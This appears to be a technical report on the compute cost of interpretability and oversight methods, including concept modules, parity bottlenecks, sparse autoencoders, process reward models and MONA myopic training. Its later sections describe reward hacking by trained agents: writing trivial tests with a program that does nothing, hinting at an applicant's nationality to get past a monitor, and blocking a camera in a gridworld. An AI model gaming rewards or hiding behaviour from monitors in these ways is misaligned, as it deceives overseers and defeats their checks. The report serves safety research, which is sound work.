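The known concepts need labelled training text. Madsen and colleagues ran a 0.6-billion-parameter model over 1.5 trillion tokens to label the concepts in each passage. At two operations per parameter per token, this took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. They put Steerling-8B's training compute at 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs. Their formula gives this figure for 1.35 trillion training tokens, so it leaves out the labelling. Labelling adds about 2.4%, which brings the total increase to roughly 6% when the module's own operations are included.

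Building the list of concepts took further compute, since the process began by extracting hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents. A developer can reuse the list and labels for later models, so the compute used to make them is shared across models. The 6% figure also excludes any change in how much the model learns from each operation.

### Is the remaining overhead small and fixed?

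To measure that change, Madsen and colleagues ran equal-compute sweeps with and without the module, on both ordinary models that predict the next token and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. They conclude that the module causes a small, fixed offset instead of a penalty that grows with scale.

The reported offset is a change in the scaling exponents, not a fixed percentage of compute. In the formula L = a × C^(−b), adding the module raised b from 0.060 to 0.070 for next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models, so loss falls faster as compute increases. Between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the ratio of actual to equivalent compute shrinks by a factor of about 1.8 for next-token models and 3.4 for diffusion models. If the module gave no advantage at the upper end of this range, it must have multiplied the compute needed at the lower end by at least those factors.

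The lines probably converge because the module distorts the results for the smallest models, an explanation Madsen and colleagues also give, rather than because a large enough model would train more efficiently with the module than without it. At 10 million parameters, the module holds most of the parameters and nearly triples the operations per token, which raises the losses at the low end and makes the line too steep. The sweeps therefore don't establish that the overhead is constant, but they do suggest that it falls over the range tested, as the operation count also implies.

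The researchers show the gap between the lines only in graphs and don't convert it to compute. If the module raised an 8-billion-parameter model's loss by 1%, that would add an 18% overhead to the 6% above, based on the earlier worked example.

Madsen and colleagues extrapolated from the small models with the module to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the finished model reached 2.72. With their exponent of 0.072, this gap of 0.11 is equivalent to 77% more compute. It is equivalent to around three times the compute after accounting for how the curve flattens as it approaches the irreducible loss, which they estimate at 1.94. Both numbers describe models with the module, so the gap is a forecasting error and not an overhead. Steerling-8B also trained on a broader mix of text than the small models. But an extrapolation that can miss by this much can't confirm an overhead of a few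 percent.

The sweeps also don't measure the effect of choosing a diffusion model over a next-token model, because they compare diffusion models that have the module only with diffusion models that lack it. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because masking gives the model a learned representation of a missing token, which is a useful baseline for measuring how much each input token mattered. A developer who currently uses a next-token model would also have to account for the effect of switching to diffusion. The reported losses don't show how large that effect is, because the diffusion figures are upper bounds on the loss while the next-token figures are exact.

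Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of six other developers' models, but such comparisons are too coarse to reveal a small overhead. Its developer also has an interest in showing that interpretability adds little overhead. A comparison with a matched 8-billion-parameter baseline would be far more convincing, though training the baseline would roughly double the total training compute.

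A developer should also budget compute for fixing problems that appear only at full scale. Midway through the 8-billion-parameter run, scores on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, began to fall. Madsen and colleagues traced this to a masking schedule that had looked slightly better in small tests. Late in the run, the known and unknown concepts began to carry overlapping information, which the small tests hadn't shown either. The model also responded poorly when the researchers strengthened a concept, because it had never seen such changes in training. They addressed these problems in a further stage of 150 billion tokens, which also improved the model's mathematics and coding. About 1.6 billion of those tokens were used to teach the model to respond to changed concepts, and in a smaller trial this training had almost no effect on other abilities.

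Even after this stage, strengthening a concept directly worked no better than asking for it in the prompt. Direct strengthening scored 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how clearly the concept appears with how well the text reads. Prompting had scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.

### Parity bottleneck layers

The ParityTransformer by Mack and colleagues makes more of the network readable. Before each layer's feed-forward part, a bottleneck replaces the hidden state with a combination of a few features (48 in the two-level version) chosen from tens of thousands. The feed-forward part receives only this combination, so its output depends on features that a researcher can list. Attention still uses the ordinary hidden state, because placing bottlenecks there made the features harder to interpret.

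A bottleneck normally needs a large learned table with a direction for every feature. Adding these tables to all 24 layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model would increase its size to 4.5 billion parameters, and the hardware would spend much of its time fetching the tables from memory. Mack and colleagues instead calculate each direction from the feature's number when they need it.

A feature's number, written in binary, determines its direction in the hidden state. Each entry of the hidden state uses a fixed subset of the binary digits, and is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative otherwise. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so an entry that uses the first and last digits is positive because it has two ones, while an entry that uses only the last digit is negative because it has one. All entries have the same size. The subsets come from an error-correcting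 code, which guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. For a width of 2,048, their overlap is at most about 0.04, where 1 would mean identical directions.

The bottleneck also saves compute when choosing features because, unlike the concept module, it doesn't score the whole list. The first group of features consists of the entries of the hidden state, which need no calculation. The bottleneck keeps the 16 strongest of these, then scores only the features linked to them and keeps 32 of those.

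To measure the cost, Mack and colleagues trained dense models with the same basic design until their losses were within 1% of the ParityTransformers' losses:

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, dense model | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
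| Ratio of total training time | 14 | 8 |

The paper estimates a range of 8 to 14 times for the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, but the 14 comes from the smaller model. These ratios are also partly based on processor time, so they don't compare operation counts alone.

Most of the extra training time comes from the extra tokens the model needs. An ordinary bottleneck with a learned table made training the larger model 3.15 times slower per token, and calculating the directions instead reduced this to 1.22. But the model still learned less from each token, so even with no slowdown per token, the larger ParityTransformer would have taken 6.7 times as long to train as the dense model.

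The fall from 14 to 8 isn't good evidence that the overhead shrinks with scale, because the two comparisons use models trained at very different ratios of tokens to parameters. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. The larger dense model had only 2.3, so it was too large for its training data. According to the formula fitted in the Chinchilla study, a dense model with about 260 million parameters could have reached the same loss with roughly 40% less compute. Against that baseline, the larger ParityTransformer would take about 14 times the compute instead of 8. In the smaller comparison, the ParityTransformer was the one with too few parameters. It had nearly 100 tokens per parameter, while the dense model had about 10, so a larger ParityTransformer could probably have reached the same loss with less compute. Equal-compute sweeps of both architectures would show whether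 the overhead shrinks with scale.

In return, the features gave researchers better control. In three well-studied tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, Mack and colleagues had to edit fewer features to change the ParityTransformer's answer than they did with separate tools applied to a dense model. But its features were harder to explain. They scored 0.80 on a test of how well a language model can describe what each feature responds to, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

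### Reading a finished model instead

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, works much like a bottleneck but stays outside the model. It turns the hidden state at one layer into a much longer list of features, keeps only a few of them active, and uses those to approximate the original state. The developer trains it after the model is finished and doesn't have to change the model, so the model loses no efficiency.

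An autoencoder with m features for a hidden state of width d has about 2dm parameters. Training it takes 12dm operations per token, the same as the concept module's largest term, and running the model to produce the hidden states takes another 2N. Unlike the concept module, an autoencoder usually trains on a small fraction of the model's training text.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 10,000 on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training an autoencoder with one million features on 10 billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 0.02% of the model's training compute. Running the model over the same text adds 0.03%, but the developer has to do this only once for all layers. One autoencoder per layer would take about 1.6% in total. With 34 million features, a single layer would take 0.7% and all 80 layers about 54%. Faster methods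 that calculate only the active features would lower these figures, while trial runs would raise them.

*Gemma Scope*, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a public set of hundreds of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took over 6 × 10²² FLOPs, more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. That is close to the total training compute of Steerling-8B and about 15% of that of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

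Small experiments show a similar gap between the two approaches. Training one 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer took Mack and colleagues about 160 GPU-hours, while all their baseline autoencoders together took about 64. A developer who wants features for every layer gets them from the ParityTransformer without further training, but this saving offsets only a small part of the gap because the dense model needs much less compute.

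Autoencoders rebuild the hidden state imperfectly. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured the effect by replacing GPT-4's hidden state at one layer with the version rebuilt from 16 million features. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. If a developer ran the model this way so that everything passing through that layer was readable, the overhead would be around 900%, comparable to that of the ParityTransformer. Developers normally run the original model and use the autoencoder only for analysis. This avoids the loss of performance, but the analysis misses whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

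That result is from 2024, and autoencoders have improved since, but more recent work has raised doubts about whether the features are real parts of the model's computation. Mack and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights produced features that seemed almost as easy to explain as those from trained networks. They also cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders with random features matched fully trained ones on several standard tests. In their survey, Barez and colleagues discuss other problems, including features that never activate, duplicated features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different seed.

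These doubts are the best argument for building interpretability into the model, because a bottleneck's features are part of the computation by design. But for a large developer, this could take far more compute than training autoencoders. In the example above, a ParityTransformer that needed eight times the baseline's compute would add 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, enough to train the million-feature autoencoders for all 80 layers more than 400 times.

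## Rewarding reasoning steps instead of final answers

A developer can shape the reasoning that a model writes out by rewarding sound steps as well as correct answers. This usually means running a second model to score the steps, which typically adds tens of percent to the compute for RL. Training the second model to recognise bad steps can add anywhere from almost nothing to several times the compute of the RL itself, and published comparisons often omit this training compute.

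### From final answers to steps

Outcome supervision scores only the result of an attempt, while process supervision scores every step. To check the result of a mathematics problem, a short program compares the final answer with the known one, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats the compute this takes as negligible. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, but process supervision marks the step with the first mistake.

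Process supervision began partly as a safety measure. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), raised the concern that a system rewarded only for results might achieve them deceptively, such as by subtly manipulating people to raise a metric. People have to understand a step before they can approve it, so step rewards should favour reasoning that people can follow. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), made a similar argument. Both arguments assume that someone judges the steps on their merits. Much of the safety benefit can disappear if a step earns credit only because it tends to lead to a correct answer.

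### How a process reward model works

A process reward model is usually a language model fine-tuned to estimate, after each step, the probability that the solution is correct so far. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and if one step drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08.

RL can use the scores in several ways. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives their average and the final answer equal weight in the reward. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores only on problems where every attempt fails. Both papers use GRPO, a form of RL that generates a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all attempts fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from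 them, unless step scores show that some were better than others.

A reward model can score a whole solution in one forward pass. If it is as large as the model being trained, this adds 25% to RL compute, the same as a reference model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes scoring as considerably less demanding than generation, but says that step rewards may need several passes. Scoring takes less hardware time because the reward model processes all tokens at once, though it uses the same number of operations per parameter.

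Learning from failed attempts also takes compute. A developer who discards groups in which every attempt failed uses only 2N per token on those groups. Scoring and learning from them raises this to 10N. If a quarter of all groups fail, learning from them raises RL compute by 31%, with scoring accounting for less than a third of the increase.

### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues paid annotators to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to grade-school word problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. They then trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The best version trained with an outcome-based reward model gave wrong final answers 12.7% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the best version trained with a step-based one.

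The models differed in their reasoning. After RL on final answers alone, the best model that had not trained on worked solutions made a wrong step in 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8% for the model trained with step rewards. These rates are noisy, and their ranges overlap if one counts either only the errors both raters found or every error at least one rater found. Using a reward model trained on outcomes to select the attempts for training lowered the rate to 5.5%, even without worked solutions. The reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it had trained on.

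The step-based method generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the best one, so it generated 96 solutions' worth of text for each solution used in training. The outcome-based methods also generated 96 solutions per problem, so step rewards required no extra generation. But the reward model was as large as the model being trained and scored every candidate, which nearly doubled the operations compared with checking final answers.

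Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their reward models, fine-tuned from GPT-4, chose the best of many solutions to each problem. The step-based model's choices were correct for 78% of the problems in a test set. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 73% of the time, compared with 64% for an outcome-based reward model and 61% for a majority vote.

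Training on human labels takes little compute, and the annotators' time is the larger expense. At about 40 tokens per step, training a 100-billion-parameter reward model once on all 800,000 steps would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.0003% of the compute for pretraining a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens. Generating the solutions adds somewhat more compute, because Lightman and colleagues discarded many and showed annotators mainly the convincing wrong ones.

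### Labels from rollouts

Much of the later work replaced the annotators with computation. In the approach that Math-Shepherd popularised in 2024, a model completes a partial solution several times, and a program counts how many completions reach the correct answer. If none do, the latest step is probably wrong.

For a solution with ten steps of equal length, a model might write 8 rollouts from the end of each of the first nine steps. The tenth needs none because a program can check the answer. A rollout from the first step has nine steps, one from the second has eight, and so on down to one. One rollout from each point adds up to 45 steps, or 4.5 solutions, so 8 from each add up to 36 solutions' worth of text.

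At 2N operations per token, this takes 72N for every token in the original solution, compared with the usual 8N for generating the solution and learning from it once. The labels therefore take nine times as much compute as the solution. With S steps and K rollouts from each, the multiple is

K × (S − 1) / 8

This estimate assumes that the model in training writes the rollouts, that they are as long as the rest of the original solution, and that the software saves its computation for the partial solution. If the software reprocesses the partial solution for every rollout, the multiple doubles to 18. The 8 in the formula also assumes that the model is trained on everything it generates. In one agent training run in *Divergent Paths* (2026), generation took 89% of the FLOPs, partly because many attempts were never used to update the model. At that share, the labels would take about 32 times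 as much compute as an average attempt. Counting FLOPs also understates the hardware time, since processors run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it.

A developer can use fewer rollouts for steps whose result is clear. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) replaced a fixed 16 rollouts per step with about 7 for steps that almost always or almost never led to a correct answer, and 20 for uncertain ones. However, their solutions averaged 11 steps of 65 tokens, compared with 6 or 7 steps of 32 to 46 tokens in older datasets. Even with 7 rollouts at every step, labelling one of these longer solutions requires generating about twice as much text as labelling a typical older one with 16. Rollouts per step are therefore a poor measure of compute, though this comparison isn't a fair test of the method because different models may have written the solutions.

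The multiple of nine applies to each labelled solution, and a developer needs labels only for the reward model's training set. Suppose an RL run uses 2 million solutions and the developer labels another 100,000, or 5% as many. Writing these solutions, labelling them and training a reward model of equal size on them adds 50% to the RL compute. Scoring the 2 million solutions adds another 25%, for a total of 75%. This adds 6% to total training compute if RL makes up 8% of it, and 64% if RL makes up 85%. A second run that reuses the reward model needs only the 25% for scoring. Labelling all 2 million solutions with rollouts would instead multiply the RL compute by ten.

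### DeepSeek's objections

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but abandoned them. The company argued that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels didn't scale. It also warned of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high scores without reasoning better. Preventing this means retraining the reward model, which takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth their compute in large-scale RL.

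Later work has reduced some of these problems. Producing labels now takes much less compute, and developers can limit reward hacking by using step scores only where the answer check gives no signal. *VeriGate* (2026), which introduced the rule that Gan and colleagues follow, still warns that using a process reward model as the main reward is risky. Steps also remain hard to define and judge outside mathematics.

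### Labels from judges and from outcomes

A language model can judge all the steps of a solution in one response. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), the model compares the solution with a reference solution, explains its assessment of each step and then labels the step. The paper reports competitive results using 2.3 times fewer tokens than a method that searches through many rollouts.

The judge's size matters as much as the number of tokens. Suppose it reads the solution and a reference of the same length, then writes comments twice as long as the solution. This takes 8M operations per solution token. The table compares this with the other sources of labels for the ten-step solution, where 1 is the compute for generating the solution and learning from it once:

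| Source of step labels | Compute for labels |
|---|---|
| People | 0 |
| A program that checks each step | About 0 |
| Judge of the same size as the model in training | 1 |
| Judge ten times larger | 10 |
| 8 rollouts per step | 9 |
| 8 rollouts per step, rereading each partial solution | 18 |

A developer may not need step labels to train on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to check other models' solutions. The model reasons about a solution, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct, but it is rewarded only for that prediction. Checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, so training should also improve its step labels.

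The checker learned from only 3,200 solutions. Training raised its score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model that learned from rollouts and a stronger model's judgements scored 78.3, and a 7-billion-parameter one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5. Training the checker would take only 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, even with eight attempts per solution that all reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens.

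The improvement was much smaller when Fan and colleagues used the checker to choose among eight solutions to a problem. Its choices were correct 73.3% of the time, up from 72.8% before training. Annotators separately reviewed 60 cases from a slightly weaker version and found that it had located the first mistake and explained it correctly in 38. A different model, trained in the same way, kept improving at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse, probably because it had found a shortcut.

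This method also moves compute from labelling to scoring. The weaker version wrote about 1,800 tokens to check each solution. If such a checker were as large as the model in training, scoring a 500-token solution would add about 116% to RL compute, compared with 25% for a reward model that scores in a single pass. Fan and colleagues didn't use their checker to train another model with RL, so its value for that purpose is unknown.

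### Step rewards in recent training runs

Gan and colleagues tested their reward model in RL. They trained it on a random 20% of the human-labelled solutions, mixed with three times as many solutions that had only an outcome label. The model estimates how likely each step is to break a valid line of reasoning and how likely it is to repair a broken one. Combining these estimates gives the probability that the reasoning is valid at the end, so an outcome label can also help train the model's estimates for earlier steps.

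They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 8,000 mathematics problems, using the same settings for every method:

| Training method | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| GRPO with final answers only | 63.0% |
| Adding a standard process reward model | 59.0% |
| Adding a process reward model that also learned from outcomes | 65.4% |

A poor reward model therefore cancelled the benefit of RL, while a better one added 2.4 points. The entire gain came from AIME, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. The average on the other five tests was 70.7%, slightly below the 70.9% from rewarding final answers alone. Step rewards may help most on hard problems, where all attempts often fail, but a gain on one test is weak evidence for this.

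All methods had the same RL budget, but it excluded the reward model's own compute. The outcome-labelled dataset had been ranked and filtered using a 72-billion-parameter reward model. If each solution had 500 tokens, scoring just the examples needed for one pass of training would have taken about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, compared with at most about 8 × 10¹⁸ for the RL run. Gan and colleagues didn't have to repeat this work because the dataset was public, but a developer in a field without such a dataset would have to do it.

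Qiu and colleagues worked on data analysis, where an agent writes and runs code over several steps. They first tried existing reward models, which had been trained mostly on mathematics. These models often missed code that ran without an error but produced a wrong result, and they gave low scores to harmless exploratory mistakes, such as guessing a column name. None of the three models tested did better than a majority vote at choosing among several attempts.

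The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on about 7,000 examples labelled by much larger models. It can run code to check a step, and it gives half marks for a mistake the agent can correct. In 100 spot checks, the labels agreed with human experts 86% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, the new reward model chose correctly 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote.

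They also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter agent, which scored 78.7% and 64.8% on two data-analysis tests. An agent trained only on outcomes scored lower on both, although the paper shows its scores only in a graph. The outcome-only agent stopped improving after about 200 updates, while the one with step rewards kept improving.

The paper doesn't compare the two agents at equal compute, and the difference could be large. Each check used about 21,500 tokens on average, which takes as much compute as the agent needs to generate and learn from about 3,100 tokens of its own. One check per 3,100-token attempt would double the RL compute, and one check per 500-token step would multiply it by seven. Reusing stored computation between turns would lower these figures, while counting the separate models that the checker consults about images and documents would raise them.

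### Does process supervision have a negative overhead?

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a post about Lightman and colleagues' results, claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain".

The experiments don't establish that rewarding steps saves training compute. Lightman and colleagues didn't use RL to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that a reward model based on steps is better at choosing among finished solutions than one based on final answers, which can save compute when the system is in use. Uesato and colleagues did use RL, but found no clear difference in final-answer accuracy.

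Learning more from each example also doesn't necessarily save compute. Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model learned about as much from carefully chosen solutions as from 2.6 times as many random ones. But to choose up to 200 solutions per problem, they had to generate and score 1,000. If all the models were the same size, this approach would take slightly more compute than generating, labelling and training on the equivalent 520 random solutions. Choosing solutions this way is worthwhile mainly when each label is expensive.

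The same applies to RL. Suppose step rewards let a model reach the baseline's performance with half as many solutions. With a reward model of equal size, RL then takes 37.5% less compute. In the rollout example, creating each labelled solution and training the reward model on it takes ten times the compute of an ordinary RL solution, so the saving disappears once the number of labelled solutions exceeds 3.75% of the number the baseline would have used. With human labels, or a reward model shared across several runs, step rewards could well save compute overall.

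The case is weaker for open-ended tasks. A mathematical solution is usually correct if every step is correct, which helps explain why outcome training taught Fan and colleagues' checker to judge steps. On agent tasks, the same method improved the checker's accuracy at finding the first error by only 5.4 points, to 49.1%. An agent can fail by ending its search too early, with no single step clearly at fault. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers often have to estimate the value of an agent's action from the eventual outcome. It proposes programs that check steps directly, but these work only where someone can state in advance what makes a step valid.

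Rollouts also take much more compute for agents. By the formula above, 8 rollouts from each step of a 100-step task take 99 times the compute of the original attempt. Each rollout needs its own copy of the files and programs as they stood at that step. For long tasks, a small judge or a step-checking program is therefore more realistic.

### Checking whether a paper counted its labels

Papers that count label generation usually give it a separate term in their compute formulas. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), for example, adds a term for the attempts a developer generates before training starts. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026), which concerns a different kind of training label, lists label computation separately, at 20–24% of training FLOPs.

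If a paper has no such term, the best place to look is the description of the training data. Phrases such as "the same optimization budget" often cover only the model being trained, as they do for Gan and colleagues. A graph with training steps or labelled examples on the horizontal axis doesn't show how much compute each label took. When the labels come from a public dataset, someone else has already used the compute to produce them, and the paper that introduced the dataset may give the number of rollouts or the size of the judge. Fan and colleagues list eight Nvidia A800s but no running time, which isn't enough to work out the compute.

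An incomplete compute count can still be useful if it bounds the missing compute. *Divergent Paths* uses an auxiliary model whose developer hasn't disclosed its size, so the paper also calculates the result as if this model were as large as the one in training. This reduces the reported saving by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. A reader can do the same for step labels by assuming a judge of the largest plausible size, or 8 to 16 rollouts per step, and checking whether the claimed saving remains.

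## Training agents on short horizons

Ordinary RL credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn harmful plans that span several steps even if each step is rewarded separately. A developer can remove this credit by training each action only on its immediate reward. Shortening the horizon this way takes no extra operations, but judging the actions can add anywhere from tens of percent to many times the compute for RL. The agent also no longer learns some useful strategies, and the overhead from losing them is unknown for realistic tasks.

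### Reward hacking over several steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. A chatbot that flatters users to get good ratings, by contrast, hacks its reward in a single step. In a multi-step case, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. Easy tests earn nothing extra by themselves, and a bad program would fail good tests, but a bad program with easy tests gets full marks.

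Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which fails when nobody notices. Long tasks make this failure more likely, because they give the agent more chances to tamper with the checks and can lead it into situations that people have never seen.

### From the ordinary objective to MONA

Let r₀ be the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Ordinary RL trains the agent to maximise the expected value of

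r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

up to the end of the task. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In current agent training most of these rewards are zero. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, gives the agent one reward when the task ends and none before. That reward reinforces every action leading up to it, including any that prepared a hack.

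A myopic objective sets the discount factor γ to 0, so only the immediate reward r₀ counts. Training then gives an action no credit for later rewards, so it no longer reinforces the early steps of a reward hack or useful preparation. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the agent would learn only from its last action.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, therefore adds a second reward, A₀:

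r₀ + A₀

The approval A₀ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule. An agent trained this way can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

A developer can also choose a horizon between these extremes. With a horizon of M steps, the agent learns from the next M rewards, and approval stands in for all later rewards.

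MONA does not address single-step hacks, so the agent can still gain by making an action look better than it is. It also does not guarantee that multi-step hacks never occur, because the first step of a hack may happen to look good on its own, or the model may have picked up a long-term goal elsewhere in its training.

### Why approval can't depend on outcomes

The overseer has to judge how good an action looks without checking what it led to. If it waited to see how each attempt turned out and then approved of the steps in the successful ones, its approval would reward early steps for the final outcome, as ordinary RL does, and training would again encourage the agent to prepare hacks.

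Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder form of outcome-based approval. Their agent summarised loan applications, and a frozen model made a decision from each summary. The approval the agent received was the reward for that decision. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model towards the hack, even though its training was still myopic.

They rank six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

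| Where approval comes from | Dependence on outcomes |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | None |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | None |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | Indirect, since it may foresee the reward from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task and uses the resulting reward | Direct, but limited to hacks the overseer might complete, even unknowingly |
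| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Direct, but limited to what the simulator reproduces |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Complete, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary RL |

The main experiments used the second method, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. The first method is more restrictive because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.

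The rule against using outcomes excludes the rollout labels from the previous section, including Math-Shepherd's. In a post about the paper, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes". By the same logic, a developer should not use a reward model trained on such labels. In the comments, one of the researchers suggests a small exception for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could see the screen immediately after each action, which seems safe and would prevent simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link.

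### What the overseer's judgement costs

The training update takes no more compute than in ordinary RL. The developer splits each attempt into single steps, adds approval to the reward for each step and trains as usual. One of the MONA researchers said that running MONA was about as hard as running ordinary RL, in the discussion under *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a 2025 guide for grant applicants. The researcher added that the experiments had largely avoided the problem of defining approval for a realistic task.

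The compute for approval depends mainly on how much the overseer writes about each step. A reader of the post imagined an agent whose actions are 10 tokens long, with other models writing 10,000 tokens of debate about each one. If those models are as large as the agent, the debate takes 20,000N operations per action, which is 250 times the 80N that the rest of RL takes to generate the action and learn from it.

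The reply was that steps should be about 100 times longer, and that a single human or model could judge them. With steps of 1,000 tokens, the same debate would add 250% to RL compute. A single judge that reads each step and writes 500 tokens about it would add about 38%, assuming it stores its computation for earlier steps. If it rereads the whole history at each step, judging a 100-step task takes about 13 times as much compute as the rest of RL.

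Longer steps save compute but weaken the protection, because MONA has no effect on hacks within a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, this could force the developer back towards short steps, which take more compute to judge.

The excluded rollout labels need no human judgement, but they take so much compute on long tasks that a developer can often use less by replacing them with a model judge. Developers who use only a final check are less likely to benefit, because that check takes almost no compute and doesn't judge individual steps. They would have to add a judge, which would take more compute, and people's time if no model is good enough.

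Short horizons can save some compute too. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on very long tasks, where a full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so its developers raise the time limit in stages. With myopic training, a developer can reward each step as soon as the overseer has judged it. A developer can also store trajectories and train on individual steps from them. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) does something similar. It takes the earlier steps from trajectories generated in advance, and a judge model scores each new action given those steps, without reference answers.

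### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. In each setting, both methods received the same step rewards, so only the horizon differed.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and the researchers trained the model with each method using ten random seeds. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

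After about 500 updates, the agent trained with ordinary RL had begun to hack. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct, so the overseer had no reason to object to them when giving the step reward. The MONA agent called the sorting function instead. The ordinary RL agent earned more measured reward, but the MONA agent did much better on separate tests that neither had seen. The MONA agent also tried the hack during training, but nothing reinforced it.

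### Deciding on loans

The same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. The best average score was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without using nationality and 1 with it.

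Ordinary RL came close to a perfect score, although the monitor almost never raised an alarm. The agent had learned to hint at nationality through its wording. Farquhar's talk *Optimization around Control* describes two summaries of the same application with only the nationality changed. One compares the loan with the applicant's income, which makes it look small, and the other compares it with their disposable income. When the researchers changed the nationality but not the correct decision, the ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

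### Blocking a camera

The language-model tasks had only two steps, so the researchers used a gridworld to study longer horizons. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The developer wants the agent to push in one box, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both.

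The researchers produced approval by calculating the future value of each action for an agent that always behaves as intended, then adding random noise to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. They varied the optimisation horizon from one step to the full 50.

With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough to learn the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made hacking more common. The agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all when approval was noisier, but some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking even with a lot of noise. Longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, a developer doesn't know how many steps a hack would take, so they have to choose the horizon cautiously.

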